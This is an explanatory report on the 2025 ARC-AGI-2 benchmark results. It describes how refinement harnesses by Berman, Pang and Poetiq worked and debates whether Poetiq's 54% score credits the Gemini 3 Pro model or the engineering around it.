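# Refinement harnesses and base models in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 results

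## What ARC-AGI-2 tests and what counts as a model's own score

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of puzzles on coloured grids that tests whether an AI system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, released it in March 2025 and runs leading commercial models on it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had two verified scores by the end of 2025. It scored 31% on its own and 54% inside a program by the company Poetiq that made it check and revise its answers. The dispute is over whether the 54% score measures the model or the program around it.

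### The puzzles

An ARC task gives the solver a few demonstration pairs, usually three, each with an input grid and its correct output grid. The solver must then produce the outputs for one or two test inputs. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, which a computer receives as the digits 0 to 9. The solver chooses the output's height and width as well as its contents. The rules on the dataset's page, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, require an exact match, so one wrong cell means failure. People and machines both get two attempts at each test input. ARC Prize (2025) explained at the launch that some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and need a second guess, and that the extra attempt also covers unintended ambiguities.

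François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the original ARC, includes a simple task in which a red object moves towards a blue object until they touch. Suppose that in the first pair the blue object is to the right of the red one, with three empty columns between them, and in the output the red object has moved three columns to the right. "Move red three cells right" fits that pair. In the second pair the blue object is below the red one, with five empty rows between them, and the red object moves down five rows, so the first rule fails. "Move red towards blue until they touch" fits both pairs, and it also fits a third where the blue object is on the left. If the test input has blue above red with four empty rows between them, the answer is the same grid with the red object four rows higher.

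A solver can use the demonstration pairs both to learn a rule and to test it. It can try any proposed rule on the demonstration inputs and compare the results with the known outputs without using up an attempt. The 2025 harnesses relied heavily on this check.

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but makes the rules interact. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key. The solver counts the holes in a shape, finds the rectangle with the same number and paints the shape in that rectangle's colour. In other tasks, the rule depends on context. For example, the colour of the shapes' outlines may determine whether the solver stacks them at the left or the right of the grid.

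The designers also wanted puzzles that brute-force search could not solve. In the first ARC competition in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but all the entries combined solved 49%, mostly by searching through huge numbers of possible programs. ARC Prize removed every task solved in 2020 from the new evaluation sets. In May 2025 the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3%, and Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise.

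### Why outside help and cost matter

Chollet designed ARC around a definition of intelligence. A system's intelligence, on this account, is its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and measuring it means allowing for three other quantities. Priors are what the system already knows at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations depart from the ones it has practised on. Schematically, each task contributes

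skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the measure averages this over many tasks, weighted by how much each one matters.

The formal version measures information by the length of computer programs. A system's priors for a task are the fraction of the shortest program that solves the task well enough that is already supplied by the system's initial state. If an engineer writes the solution into the system beforehand, that fraction approaches 1 and the generalisation difficulty for that system approaches 0, so the task adds almost nothing to its measured intelligence, however well it scores. Chollet gives the example of a programmer who solves an IQ-test question and codes up the answer: "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's." ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* applies the same reasoning to the foundation's benchmark, where a score that rests on built-in task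 knowledge measures "the developer's cleverness".

A harness is a milder case than the IQ-test program, because its developer has not seen the hidden tasks and cannot write in their answers. But the developer knows the format and that solutions can be checked against the demonstration pairs, and may have learned which instructions help on puzzles of this kind. Under Chollet's formula, all of this is prior knowledge and should count against the result. Nobody can say by how much, since Chollet thought it generally impractical to quantify priors in full. The formula also counts whatever a model learned about ARC-like puzzles in training, so a score without a harness is not necessarily free of prior knowledge.

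The theory gives less support for measuring cost. The 2019 formula is about how efficiently a system uses information, and Chollet listed computation, time and energy only as possible additions. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, it made cost a standard part of every result, arguing that an exhaustive search with unlimited resources would eventually solve the puzzles without being intelligent. Dollars per task are a crude substitute for what Chollet defined, and the figure changes whenever a company changes its prices, but it can be used to compare machines with paid human testers.

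*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions whether the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, as Chollet defines it, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use to build tests, and did not claim that his was the only true one. The definition has had its influence through those tests.

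### Four sets of tasks

The definition only works if neither the system nor its developer has seen the test, so ARC Prize keeps most of its evaluation tasks hidden.

| Set | Tasks | Who has access | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Anyone | Learning the format and basic concepts |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone | Developers' own scores |
| Semi-private | 120 | ARC Prize; companies receive the tasks when it tests their models | Verified scores of commercial models and selected harnesses |
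| Private | 120 | ARC Prize and a few trusted parties | Final ranking in the prize competition |

The set is called "semi-private" because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to its maker's servers. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires companies to agree not to retain the data, but says some leakage is possible over time. Scores on the public set are weaker evidence. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* noted, about the first version of the benchmark, that many language models have trained on data from the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public solutions are. A score is verified if ARC Prize ran the test itself on unpublished tasks.

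Chollet and colleagues assigned tasks to the three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. A system that has not overfitted should therefore score about the same on each. The foundation uses this to check outside submissions, accepting a new ARC-AGI-2 score only if the public and semi-private results are within three points of each other.

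### The two human figures

The launch table gave two human scores on ARC-AGI-2, 100% and 60%. The 100% describes the tasks rather than any person's performance. It means that at least two people solved each task within two attempts. ARC Prize discarded candidate tasks that did not meet this bar, so the figure would have been 100% regardless of the testers' ability. The 60% is the average tester's success rate and is the figure to compare with a model's score.

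The data come from 407 people who worked alone at computers in a conference room, in 90-minute sessions. They received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each task they solved. Across all the candidate puzzles, including many left out of the benchmark, they succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts. For the final tasks, Chollet and colleagues report that participants solved 66% of the test inputs they attempted, or 75% when the results are aggregated by task. The average listed on the dataset page for the public evaluation tasks is also 66%. According to the notes to the launch table, the 60% figure applies to the semi-private set, so it is the relevant one for commercial models.

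That figure may still be too high. *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses a chart in the technical paper which suggests that about 4.8 people solved the average semi-private task. If nine or ten people tried each task, the average success rate is 53% or lower. Nine or ten is the average given in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a summary of the testing, but the technical paper says between two and ten people attempted each final task, and fewer testers would mean a higher success rate. An average of 53% on one set and 66% on another would also contradict the one-point calibration, as would 60% and 66%. The post also argues that people with 90 minutes and $5 per solution do best by skipping the hard puzzles, so the averages may understate what they could do with more patience.

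About 60% is a reasonable working figure, but it could be off by several percentage points. This uncertainty matters for the harness debate because Poetiq's 54% is below the official average and just above the LessWrong estimate.

### Testing a model alone

In this report, a base model is a released model run as its maker serves it, with no outside program steering it. Machine-learning researchers normally use the term for a model fresh from pretraining, before the further training that turns it into an assistant. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* has a category of "Base LLMs" for language models that answer without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4.5. Gemini 3 Pro is a finished product that reasons before it answers, so it is a base model only in this report's sense, and only when no program outside Google's own service steers it.

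When ARC Prize tests such a model on ARC-AGI-2, the model receives the task and returns an answer grid without using tools. It therefore cannot check a rule by writing and running a program, and it cannot search the web, which might leak the hidden tasks. The prompt does not mention ARC or say which digit stands for which colour. ARC Prize bases the score on a single run, caps the run's cost at $10,000, and calculates the cost per task from retail prices. Many models let the user set how long they reason, and ARC Prize often tests more than one setting, so even a model alone can have several scores.

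A score from a single run on 120 tasks is somewhat noisy. Each task is worth 0.8 percentage points, and if we treat the tasks as a random sample of similar puzzles, a score near 31% has a standard error of about four points. Two models three points apart may therefore well be equally good, but a 23-point gap is far too large to be noise.

The 54% run added a refinement loop, which proposes a solution, tests it and uses the result to propose a better one. In the red-and-blue puzzle, a loop would propose "move red three cells right", test it, and use the rule's failure on the second pair to propose a new rule. The test result, such as the share of demonstration pairs that the rule reproduces, is the feedback signal. A refinement harness is software outside the model that runs such a loop by calling the model many times. The extra calls use test-time compute, which is computation used to solve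 a task rather than to train the model.

Reasoning models also check and revise their own drafts, so the line between base model and harness depends on where the refinement loop runs. On one task from the first ARC benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens (fragments of words), while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000. Chollet and colleagues interpret such long chains of reasoning as refinement inside the commercial system. A score reported for a model alone can therefore include a great deal of refinement, if that refinement runs inside the maker's own service.

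### Three kinds of score in 2025

When ARC Prize (2025) announced the year's results in December, the best scores came from three very different set-ups.

| Kind of system | Tasks | Best score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model alone | Semi-private | 37.6% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) | $2.20 |
| Harness around a commercial model | Semi-private | 54% (Poetiq, on Gemini 3 Pro) | about $30 |
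| Kaggle entry | Private | 24% (the team NVARC) | $0.20 |

The foundation holds its annual prize competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Under the 2025 rules, entries ran without internet access, which excluded models available only through a company's servers (ARC Prize, 2025). Each entry had 12 hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors to solve 240 hidden tasks, the semi-private and private sets combined. The computing time was worth about $50, or roughly 20 cents a task. None of the 1,455 teams came near the 85% needed to unlock the $700,000 grand prize, and the runner-up scored 16.5%.

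NVARC's winning system made heavy use of artificial practice puzzles and test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples of each new task before it answers. Chollet and colleagues count test-time training as a refinement loop too, in which the weights improve. NVARC also engineered its system for these puzzles, so its 24% is no more a base model's own score than Poetiq's 54%. But NVARC had about 1/150 of Poetiq's budget per task and no access to a commercial model, and it was scored on tasks that no outside company had received.

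## How the Berman, Pang and Poetiq harnesses worked

Poetiq's harness had predecessors going back to the first version of the benchmark. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write around 8,000 Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and chose among them by how well they reproduced the demonstration pairs. His post, *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, says he also had the model revise some of the programs. Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang both started from his prompt but asked for far fewer programs and relied much more on revision.

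### Berman's 2024 system

Berman had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Python functions instead of finished grids. He explains in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* that he could check a function by running it on the demonstration inputs, but had no way to check a grid.

The method borrows from genetic algorithms, which keep the best candidate solutions and produce variations on them. Claude first wrote 50 functions, then 200 more if none of the 50 solved every demonstration pair. The harness ran each function and scored it primarily by the number of pairs it reproduced exactly and secondarily by the number of correct cells in the other pairs. The cell count alone is a poor guide. If the red object in the earlier example is a single cell on a ten-by-ten grid, a function that returns the input unchanged gets 98 of the 100 cells right.

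The harness then sent the ten best functions back to Claude, which wrote ten new versions of each. In each of two smaller rounds that followed, Claude wrote five new versions of each of five parent functions. Finally, the harness submitted the output grids from the two best functions that gave different answers on the test input.

Keeping only the best functions can leave the search stuck. In Berman's example, thirty functions solve pairs 1 and 2, a single function solves pair 3, and none solves all three. If the harness keeps the top ten, it discards the only one that solves pair 3. Berman therefore ran a second track, which he called pooling, alongside the first. It put several functions into one prompt, including at least one that solved each pair, and asked Claude to combine them. With both tracks, the system could write up to 500 functions per puzzle.

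Berman also tested whether revision worked better than asking for more first drafts. On 60 training puzzles, with 200 calls to Claude each, one large batch of functions solved 42 puzzles and four successive generations solved 45. He points out that 19 of the 45 solutions came from the later generations. But the single batch solved only three fewer puzzles without any revision, and that difference could easily be chance.

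ARC Prize verified that the full system scored 53.6% on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, according to its *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The run cost $2,900, or $29 per task. Greenblatt's run had cost $40,000 and scored 43%, based on the figures in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

### Why Berman replaced Python with English

For ARC-AGI-2, Berman kept the evolutionary search but dropped Python. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* he argues that the new rules depend so much on context that programs for them become "unwieldy, brittle code". For example, the rule for the hole-counting puzzle described earlier fits in one English sentence, "Paint each shape in the colour of the rectangle that has the same number of holes". A program also has to define a shape, a hole and a key in terms of individual cells.

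The drawback is that a computer cannot simply run an English instruction. Berman had a language model carry it out, which made every test another paid call. He used Grok 4, a reasoning model from Elon Musk's company xAI, both to write the instructions and to apply them. The harness had three stages:

1. Grok 4 writes 30 candidate instructions. For each one, separate Grok 4 calls apply it to the demonstration inputs, and the harness compares the resulting grids with the known outputs. An instruction gets credit for every pair it solves, and partial credit for the share of correct cells in the others.
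2. If no instruction solves every pair, the harness sends the five best back to Grok 4 one at a time. Each goes with the grids it produced, the correct grids, and a text diagram marking the cells where they differ. Grok 4 writes a corrected version of each.
3. If there is still no perfect instruction, the harness puts the five best so far into a single prompt, and Grok 4 writes five new instructions that combine their strengths.

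In the worst case, the harness generates 40 instructions (30 + 5 + 5). For a task with three demonstration pairs, testing each instruction takes three calls, so the harness makes about 120 scoring calls.

Berman's system scored 29.4% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set in September 2025. The run cost $3,648, or about $30 for each of the 120 tasks. Berman also reports 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per task. Early stopping can explain only part of that lower cost, because the first 30 instructions and their tests already account for about 120 of the roughly 160 calls. Most of the saving probably came from shorter reasoning on easier puzzles.

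Scoring by model call is also less reliable than running code. Grok 4 can miscount cells when applying a correct instruction, causing it to fail, or correctly fill in a detail missing from a vague instruction, allowing it to pass. The score therefore reflects both the instruction and the model's ability to follow it, and the final answer also depends on that ability.

Berman found two limits on revision. Pooling more than two instructions often exceeded the model's token limit and stalled the response, though his final design still pooled five. He also collected over 100,000 reasoning traces in which models wrote plainly false instructions. In some cases a model called an obviously asymmetrical object symmetrical and failed to recognize the mistake even after a correction, which makes an error diagram of little use.

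### Pang's library of programs

Berman's systems started every puzzle from scratch. Eric Pang considered this wasteful, since ARC puzzles draw on the same basic ideas. A system that has worked out in one puzzle that objects fall should be able to use that idea in the next. His solution, described in *arc_agi*, was a library of Python programs that grows from task to task.

Pang took the idea from DreamCoder, a 2020 system that writes programs and saves useful parts for reuse. People have to write DreamCoder's first building blocks. When two other researchers tried the approach on ARC-AGI-1, they wrote 77 by hand and scored 4.5% on the public evaluation set. Pang began with an empty library and had a language model write ordinary Python.

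For each task, Pang's harness runs every program in the library on the demonstration inputs and scores it by exact matches and correct cells, much as Berman did in 2024. It then picks two programs at random, with each program's chance of selection proportional to e^*s*, where *s* is the sum of its two scores. Pang chose this rule so that the same top program would not appear in every prompt. The harness shows Grok 4 the chosen programs and how their outputs differ from the correct ones. Grok 4 then writes new programs, and the harness adds the best one to the library even if it does not solve the task.

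Pang first ran the system on the 1,000 public training tasks, asking for one program per task. Some calls timed out or returned invalid code, so this gave him a library of 538 programs. On the semi-private set, the harness made two passes through the tasks and asked for five programs per task in each pass, for a total of ten model calls per task. By the second pass, the library also held programs written for other hidden tasks. The system scored 26.0% for $476.

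Reuse saves money because running a stored program costs almost nothing. The harness can test hundreds of old programs without calling Grok 4, then call it only to improve on a promising one. Pang contrasts his ten calls with up to 500 in Berman's 2024 system and about 8,000 in Greenblatt's. But he acknowledges that both men used older, weaker models, so some of the saving is due to Grok 4.

Berman's 2025 system is a fairer comparison with Pang's because it ran the same model on the same hidden tasks. It scored 3.4 percentage points higher, or about four tasks, and cost nearly eight times as much. Part of the cost difference comes from Pang's use of Python instead of English, which let the harness test programs without any scoring calls.

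The $476 seems to leave out the cost of building the library. The results table in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) lists Pang's cost as $3.97 per task, which comes to $476 for 120 tasks. At the same price of about 40 cents per call, the 1,000 training calls would have added roughly $400. The real figure was probably lower because the training tasks are easier. This is a one-time expense, since anyone can reuse the library.

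Pang's result also weakens Berman's argument for using English. Pang's Python programs came within a few tasks of Berman's score, and Poetiq's solver, which also writes code, later scored far higher than both.

### Poetiq's solver

In the ARC solver whose code Poetiq published, the model writes a program, and the harness runs it on the demonstration pairs, then sends any errors back to the model and asks for a better version. In the settings that Poetiq (2025) released for Gemini 3 Pro, each solver can run for up to ten rounds, and the feedback can include up to five earlier programs. A solver stops sooner if one of its programs reproduces every pair. Poetiq calls this early stopping "self-auditing", according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

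The three settings, Gemini-3-a, b and c, run one, two and eight solvers in parallel. All the solvers use the same model and prompt. They differ only in their random seeds, which also vary the order of the demonstration pairs.

When the solvers finish, a voting rule decides which answers to submit. The code, which Hale (2025) added to the repository, groups the solvers by the grids they produce for the test input. Groups with at least one program that reproduces every demonstration pair come first, in order of size. Suppose five of eight solvers find such a program, and three of them produce grid A while two produce grid B. Of the three unsuccessful solvers, two also produce B and one produces C. Under the released settings, an unsuccessful solver counts as a vote if its grid matches a successful one's. B therefore beats A by four votes to three, and C ranks below both. The harness submits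 B first and A second.

The different sizes explain how Poetiq's system could average fewer than two requests per problem, as TechTalks reports, while the verified run cost $30.57 per task. Two parallel solvers make at least two requests, so the low average can only describe a single solver that often succeeds on its first try.

The verified run must have been much larger. Gemini 3 Pro cost $0.81 per task when ARC Prize tested it alone. If each request in the harness cost about the same, the verified run's $30.57 per task would pay for about 38 requests, or between four and five rounds for each of eight solvers. At that price, one solver would cost at most about $8 per task, and two about $16. ARC Prize does not say which setting it ran, but the cost suggests it used eight solvers.

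Poetiq says the solver in its public code was produced by a "meta-system", which it has not released. TechTalks also uses "meta-system" for the solver itself. The solver is a harness designed for one puzzle format, and ARC Prize wrote in December 2025 that the refinement harnesses it was seeing were all domain-specific. The 54% score belongs to the solver and provides no evidence that the meta-system works on other problems. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the solver's design came from software and how much from Poetiq's engineers.

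### Poetiq's public claims and its verified score

Poetiq announced its first results on 20 November 2025, two weeks before ARC Prize published the verified score. It claimed to have beaten the human average of 60% on ARC-AGI-2, but The Decoder noted that the results covered only the public sets. Poetiq says it never trained its system on ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but acknowledges that the developers of the underlying models may have.

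Anyone who pays for access to Gemini can use Poetiq's released code and instructions to repeat its Gemini 3 runs on the public tasks. The official run can't be repeated this way because its tasks are secret.

The verified 54% is at least six points below the November claim. Some of that difference may come from the models, because the announcement also covered set-ups that combined Gemini 3 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while the verified run used Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq later claimed 75% with GPT-5.2, again on the public set. It also reported that the harness did about as well with Claude Opus 4.5 as with Gemini 3 Pro, at around $60 per task. ARC Prize repeated that result and attributed it to Poetiq.

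### The demonstration pairs as a check

All of these systems get their feedback from the demonstration pairs, which they use to reject bad rules, rank the rest and show the model where it went wrong. Berman noted in 2024 that ARC is a special case because answers are so easy to check this way. For an open-ended question, such as whether an argument is sound, a harness would need another judge, and a language model used as the judge could make the same mistakes as the model it was judging.

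Even in ARC the check is incomplete, because a rule can fit every demonstration pair and still be wrong. In the red-and-blue puzzle, a program could have a separate rule for each direction that occurs in the pairs (right, down and left) and otherwise return the grid unchanged. It would reproduce all three pairs, so the harness would stop. But the program would fail on the test input, where blue is above red.

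Longer searches do not solve this problem. They make the harness more likely to find a rule to submit, but that rule is no more likely to be right. Suppose each draft has a 5% chance of being the right rule and a 1% chance of being a wrong rule that happens to fit every pair. If the drafts are independent, a loop finds a rule that fits 46% of the time with ten drafts and 92% of the time with forty. In both cases, the first rule that fits has a one in six chance of being wrong.

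Voting can help with this. If most of the solvers that pass the check have found the right rule, they will agree on the test output, while solvers with wrong rules may split their votes over several grids. The harness also submits the runner-up as its second attempt. But Poetiq's solvers all use the same model and prompt, so they may make the same mistake, and a wrong rule that Gemini 3 Pro often writes can win the vote.

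## Whether the scores measure the model or the engineering

Running the same model with and without a harness on the same hidden tasks is the most direct way to measure what the harness adds. This comparison is possible for two of the 2025 results. Grok 4 scored about 16% alone and 29.4% in Berman's harness. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% alone, at $0.81 per task, and 54% in Poetiq's harness, at about $31 per task, according to ARC Prize.

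Gemini 3 Pro solved about 37 of the 120 semi-private tasks alone and 65 in the harness. The harness raised the total cost from about $97 to about $3,670, or roughly $130 for each of the 28 extra solutions, compared with about $2.60 for each task the model solved alone.

Both gains look too large to be due to chance. A score of 54% from one run on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 4.5 points. If we treat the two Gemini runs as independent samples, the 23-point difference has a standard error of about six points, so the true gain is probably between 11 and 35 points. Grok 4's gain of 13 points has a standard error of about five. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports an outside run of Berman's harness that scored 26.6% on the public evaluation set, within sampling error of the verified 29.4%.

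### The case for crediting the engineering

The argument has three premises. Both runs used the same model, Gemini 3 Pro. People at Poetiq designed the loop, or at least the software that produced it. ARC is meant to measure how well a system adapts to a new puzzle by itself. On this view, the model gets credit for the 31% and Poetiq for the other 23 points.

The model did not change, but a model does not have a single fixed score. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 43.3% at its "high" reasoning setting and 52.9% at "x-high", according to leaderboard figures reproduced in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026). Few people would credit the extra 9.6 points to whoever changed the setting rather than to the model.

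The point about human design is stronger, because Poetiq supplied the procedure of writing programs, running them on the demonstration pairs and voting on the outputs. But Gemini had to work out the rule of each hidden puzzle during the test, which is the kind of adaptation ARC is supposed to measure. Chollet's formula would still discount the score for the procedure, by an unknown amount.

Poetiq replies that it tuned its method before Gemini 3 existed, without using ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and that the method then improved about a dozen models from several companies. If so, Poetiq did not fit the harness to Gemini 3 Pro or to the hidden tasks. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* also reports Poetiq's claim that the method needed no adjustments for GPT-5.2.

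Poetiq demonstrated its harness with a dozen models on ARC-AGI-1, which has the same puzzle format as ARC-AGI-2. That is evidence that the harness works with other models, but not that it works on other kinds of task. The Decoder reports that one observer raised this objection publicly. Poetiq also has a commercial interest in the harness being general, since a method that improves any model on any task is worth far more than an ARC solver.

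### The case for crediting the model

Gemini 3 Pro wrote every program whose output Poetiq's harness submitted. A refinement loop can select among the model's drafts and ask for repairs, but neither helps if the model never writes a program that is close to correct.

The verified run's budget would pay for about 38 requests per task. Suppose each request is an independent attempt. If the model has a 5% chance of finding the right rule on one attempt, it has an 86% chance of finding it at least once in 38. If its chance per attempt is 0.1%, 38 attempts give it only about a 4% chance. Under this assumption, a harness makes a model reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally.

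Ryan Greenblatt made a version of this argument in 2024 about his own system, which sampled around 8,000 programs per puzzle. That is a tiny fraction of the possible Python programs of similar length, and a random search of that size would almost never find the right one, so GPT-4o must have ruled out most of the wrong programs.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. Harnesses send errors back to make later drafts better than the first, and a model shown where its program failed may write one it would never have written otherwise. One can reply that the model "could produce" that program too, given the right prompt, but then almost no result would count against the argument.

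A more testable prediction is that the same harness should do much better with a better model. The AI company Imbue ran one harness with identical prompts on three models. The harness keeps a population of Python programs and has the model revise them for up to 16 rounds. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) gives these results for the public evaluation set:

| Model | Alone | In the harness | Net share of failures fixed | Harness cost per task |
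|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | 25% | $2.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | 42% | $2.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | 59% | $8.71 |

The fourth column divides each gain by the share of tasks that the model failed on its own. The result is higher for stronger models, as expected if the loop depends on the model's ability to write a nearly correct program and understand what is wrong with it. But the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is uncertain because it is based on about eight extra tasks out of the 14 that the model had failed.

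The table also supports the other side. Kimi K2.5 with the harness and Gemini 3 Flash without it both score 34.0%, so the score alone is not enough to tell a better model from better engineering. Imbue measured all these scores itself, on public tasks that the models may have seen in training, and reported them in a post that also promotes its software.

Another harness shows a similar spread between base models. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which models write rules in the logic language Prolog and receive a trace of the steps each program took. On the public set, this system scored 56.7% with Gemini 3 Flash and 98.3% with GPT-5.5.

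Berman, who built one of the harnesses, also attributes the limit to the model. He thinks language models have "dead reasoning zones", areas where their logic fails. The false claims of symmetry in the reasoning traces he collected are an example.

Land's system allows a rough count of how often a harness gets past this limit. It collected up to 29 drafts for each test input from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, then had GPT-5.2 read all the reasoning and choose two answers. No draft was right for 23 of the 167 public test inputs. The system solved only one of those 23, which it could do because GPT-5.2 was allowed to propose its own answer and combined correct parts of several wrong drafts.

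### Deep Think and the colour code

Both arguments depend on separating the model from the engineering around it. Gemini 3 Deep Think makes this difficult. It scored 45% at $77.16 per task, as TechTalks reports, 14 points more than Gemini 3 Pro. Deep Think counts as a model because Google does the extra computation on its own servers, behind the customer interface. Poetiq's system counts as a harness because it works on the customer's side of that interface, though Poetiq spent less than half as much per task. The $77 figure may be inaccurate, because the leaderboard listed Deep Think as a preview. ARC Prize treats preview results as unofficial and has estimated some costs from Gemini 3 Pro's prices.

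If human design disqualifies Poetiq's gain, it should disqualify Google's too, since Google's engineers designed Deep Think. Google offers Deep Think for all kinds of questions, while Poetiq's public solver handles only ARC puzzles. This difference in generality is a good reason to treat the two systems differently, but it has nothing to do with whose servers run the loop. It also doesn't explain why Poetiq scored higher. Part of the reason may be that Poetiq's harness could run code on the demonstration pairs, which a model tested alone cannot do.

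The base score may also reflect ARC data in the model's training. While testing Gemini 3, ARC Prize noticed that Deep Think's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colours for those digits, although the prompt had given only the digits. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, but could not tell whether the data had been included deliberately or how much it helped.

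Some of Gemini 3 Pro's 31% may therefore reflect preparation by Google, much as some of the other 23 points reflect preparation by Poetiq. The colour code appears in public ARC material, so the model could have learned it without seeing any hidden task. Exposure alone cannot explain the gain from the harness, because the same model was tested with and without it. But exposure may have made the gain possible, since Chollet and colleagues note that refinement loops only work if the underlying model has enough knowledge of the domain.

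### The missing control

Compared with a single run, Poetiq's harness makes more attempts, checks them by running code, and tells the model about its errors. The 23-point gain combines all of these effects. Separating them would require knowing how well Gemini 3 Pro does with repeated sampling at the same cost. The published results lack two controls that would help. For $30.57 per task, ARC Prize could have run the model alone about 38 times and submitted the two most common answers. It could also have had Gemini write 38 separate programs, without revising any, and submitted the outputs of those that reproduce the demonstration pairs.

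Other ARC systems provide limited evidence. Berman's small test in 2024 found little difference between revision and a single large batch of drafts. In Land's public run, a simple majority vote over the drafts would have solved about 120 of the 167 test inputs, compared with 128 for the full system, so most of his score came from having many varied drafts. Land also found during development that when models built on earlier hints, their answers became more alike and the results got worse. But he did not compare independent drafts with revision at equal cost, which he lists among the experiments he could not afford.

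*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared independent attempts with successive revisions on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks for AI agents. Three models had five attempts at each task, and the task's own tests determined whether an attempt succeeded. On average, one attempt solved 67.6% of tasks, five independent attempts solved 82.0%, and five successive revisions, with the test results as feedback, solved 87.1%. About three quarters of the gain over a single attempt therefore came from trying again, and the rest from revising.

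When the models got no test results, revision did worse than independent attempts (69.3% against 72.3%). ARC's demonstration pairs give partial feedback, since they reveal many errors but cannot confirm that an answer is right. If Gemini 3 Pro behaves similarly, repeated sampling with a check would recover much of Poetiq's gain, though probably not all.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested the capability argument more directly. The researchers used software that automatically rewrites a harness, then counted how many tasks a model could solve at least once in many attempts. On 100 tasks about predicting criminal charges, the improved harness raised the average success rate by 25 points, but the number of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts rose only from 53 to 56. About five sixths of the improvement came from tasks the model had already solved at least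 once with the original harness.

They also found a clear exception. On one question that required looking up several articles, the original harness never fetched a necessary article in 128 attempts. The improved harness fetched it 125 times, and the model answered correctly 122 times. So a harness can enable a model to solve new problems by giving it information it lacked. An ARC prompt already contains the whole puzzle, but the result of running a program is new information, and Poetiq's loop may benefit from it in the same way.

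How much of a harness gain is specific to one benchmark? Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, split the gains from automatically rewritten harnesses into

gain = extra computation + overfitting + remainder

Researchers measured the effect of extra computation by giving the original harness the same computing budget as the new one, and the effect of overfitting by removing shortcuts from the new harness. Across 21 settings with significant gains, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, so at most about a third could be general improvement. In an extreme case, a harness for simulated household chores scored 100% without calling the model, because the solutions were hard-coded in the software.

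These percentages do not apply to Poetiq's result. Ding and colleagues measured gains on the same tasks the software had used to improve the harness, whereas ARC Prize tested Poetiq on hidden tasks, where hard-coded solutions are useless. Their method still applies to Poetiq's harness, but the only known quantity in the equation is the total gain of 23 points.

The results also lack repeated runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three popular coding harnesses. On a set of 45 hard tasks, a median of 13% of outcomes changed both when they switched harnesses and when they reran the same one. At that rate, rerunning 120 tasks would change about 16 outcomes, some for better and some for worse, which is too few to produce a net gain of 28. Liu and Han compared established harnesses with one another, so their result does not show that a harness adds nothing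 to a bare model.

### Later models without a harness

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, six days after ARC Prize announced Poetiq's verified score. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% without a refinement harness at $15.72 per task, about half the cost of Poetiq's system. The standard GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task. The programmer Simon Willison noted that its predecessor, GPT-5.1, had scored 17.6%.

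A harness soon took the lead again. On 3 February 2026, ARC Prize announced a verified 72.9% for Land's three-model system, at $38.99 per task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, suggests that different models contribute strategies that more samples from one model would not, but Land did not run that comparison either. His abstract also mixes up the two kinds of score, listing Gemini 3 Pro as a "standalone" model with 54.0%, which is the score of Poetiq's harness.

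Later that month, a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at $13.62 per task, according to Imbue. That beat Land's system by about 12 points for roughly a third of the cost.

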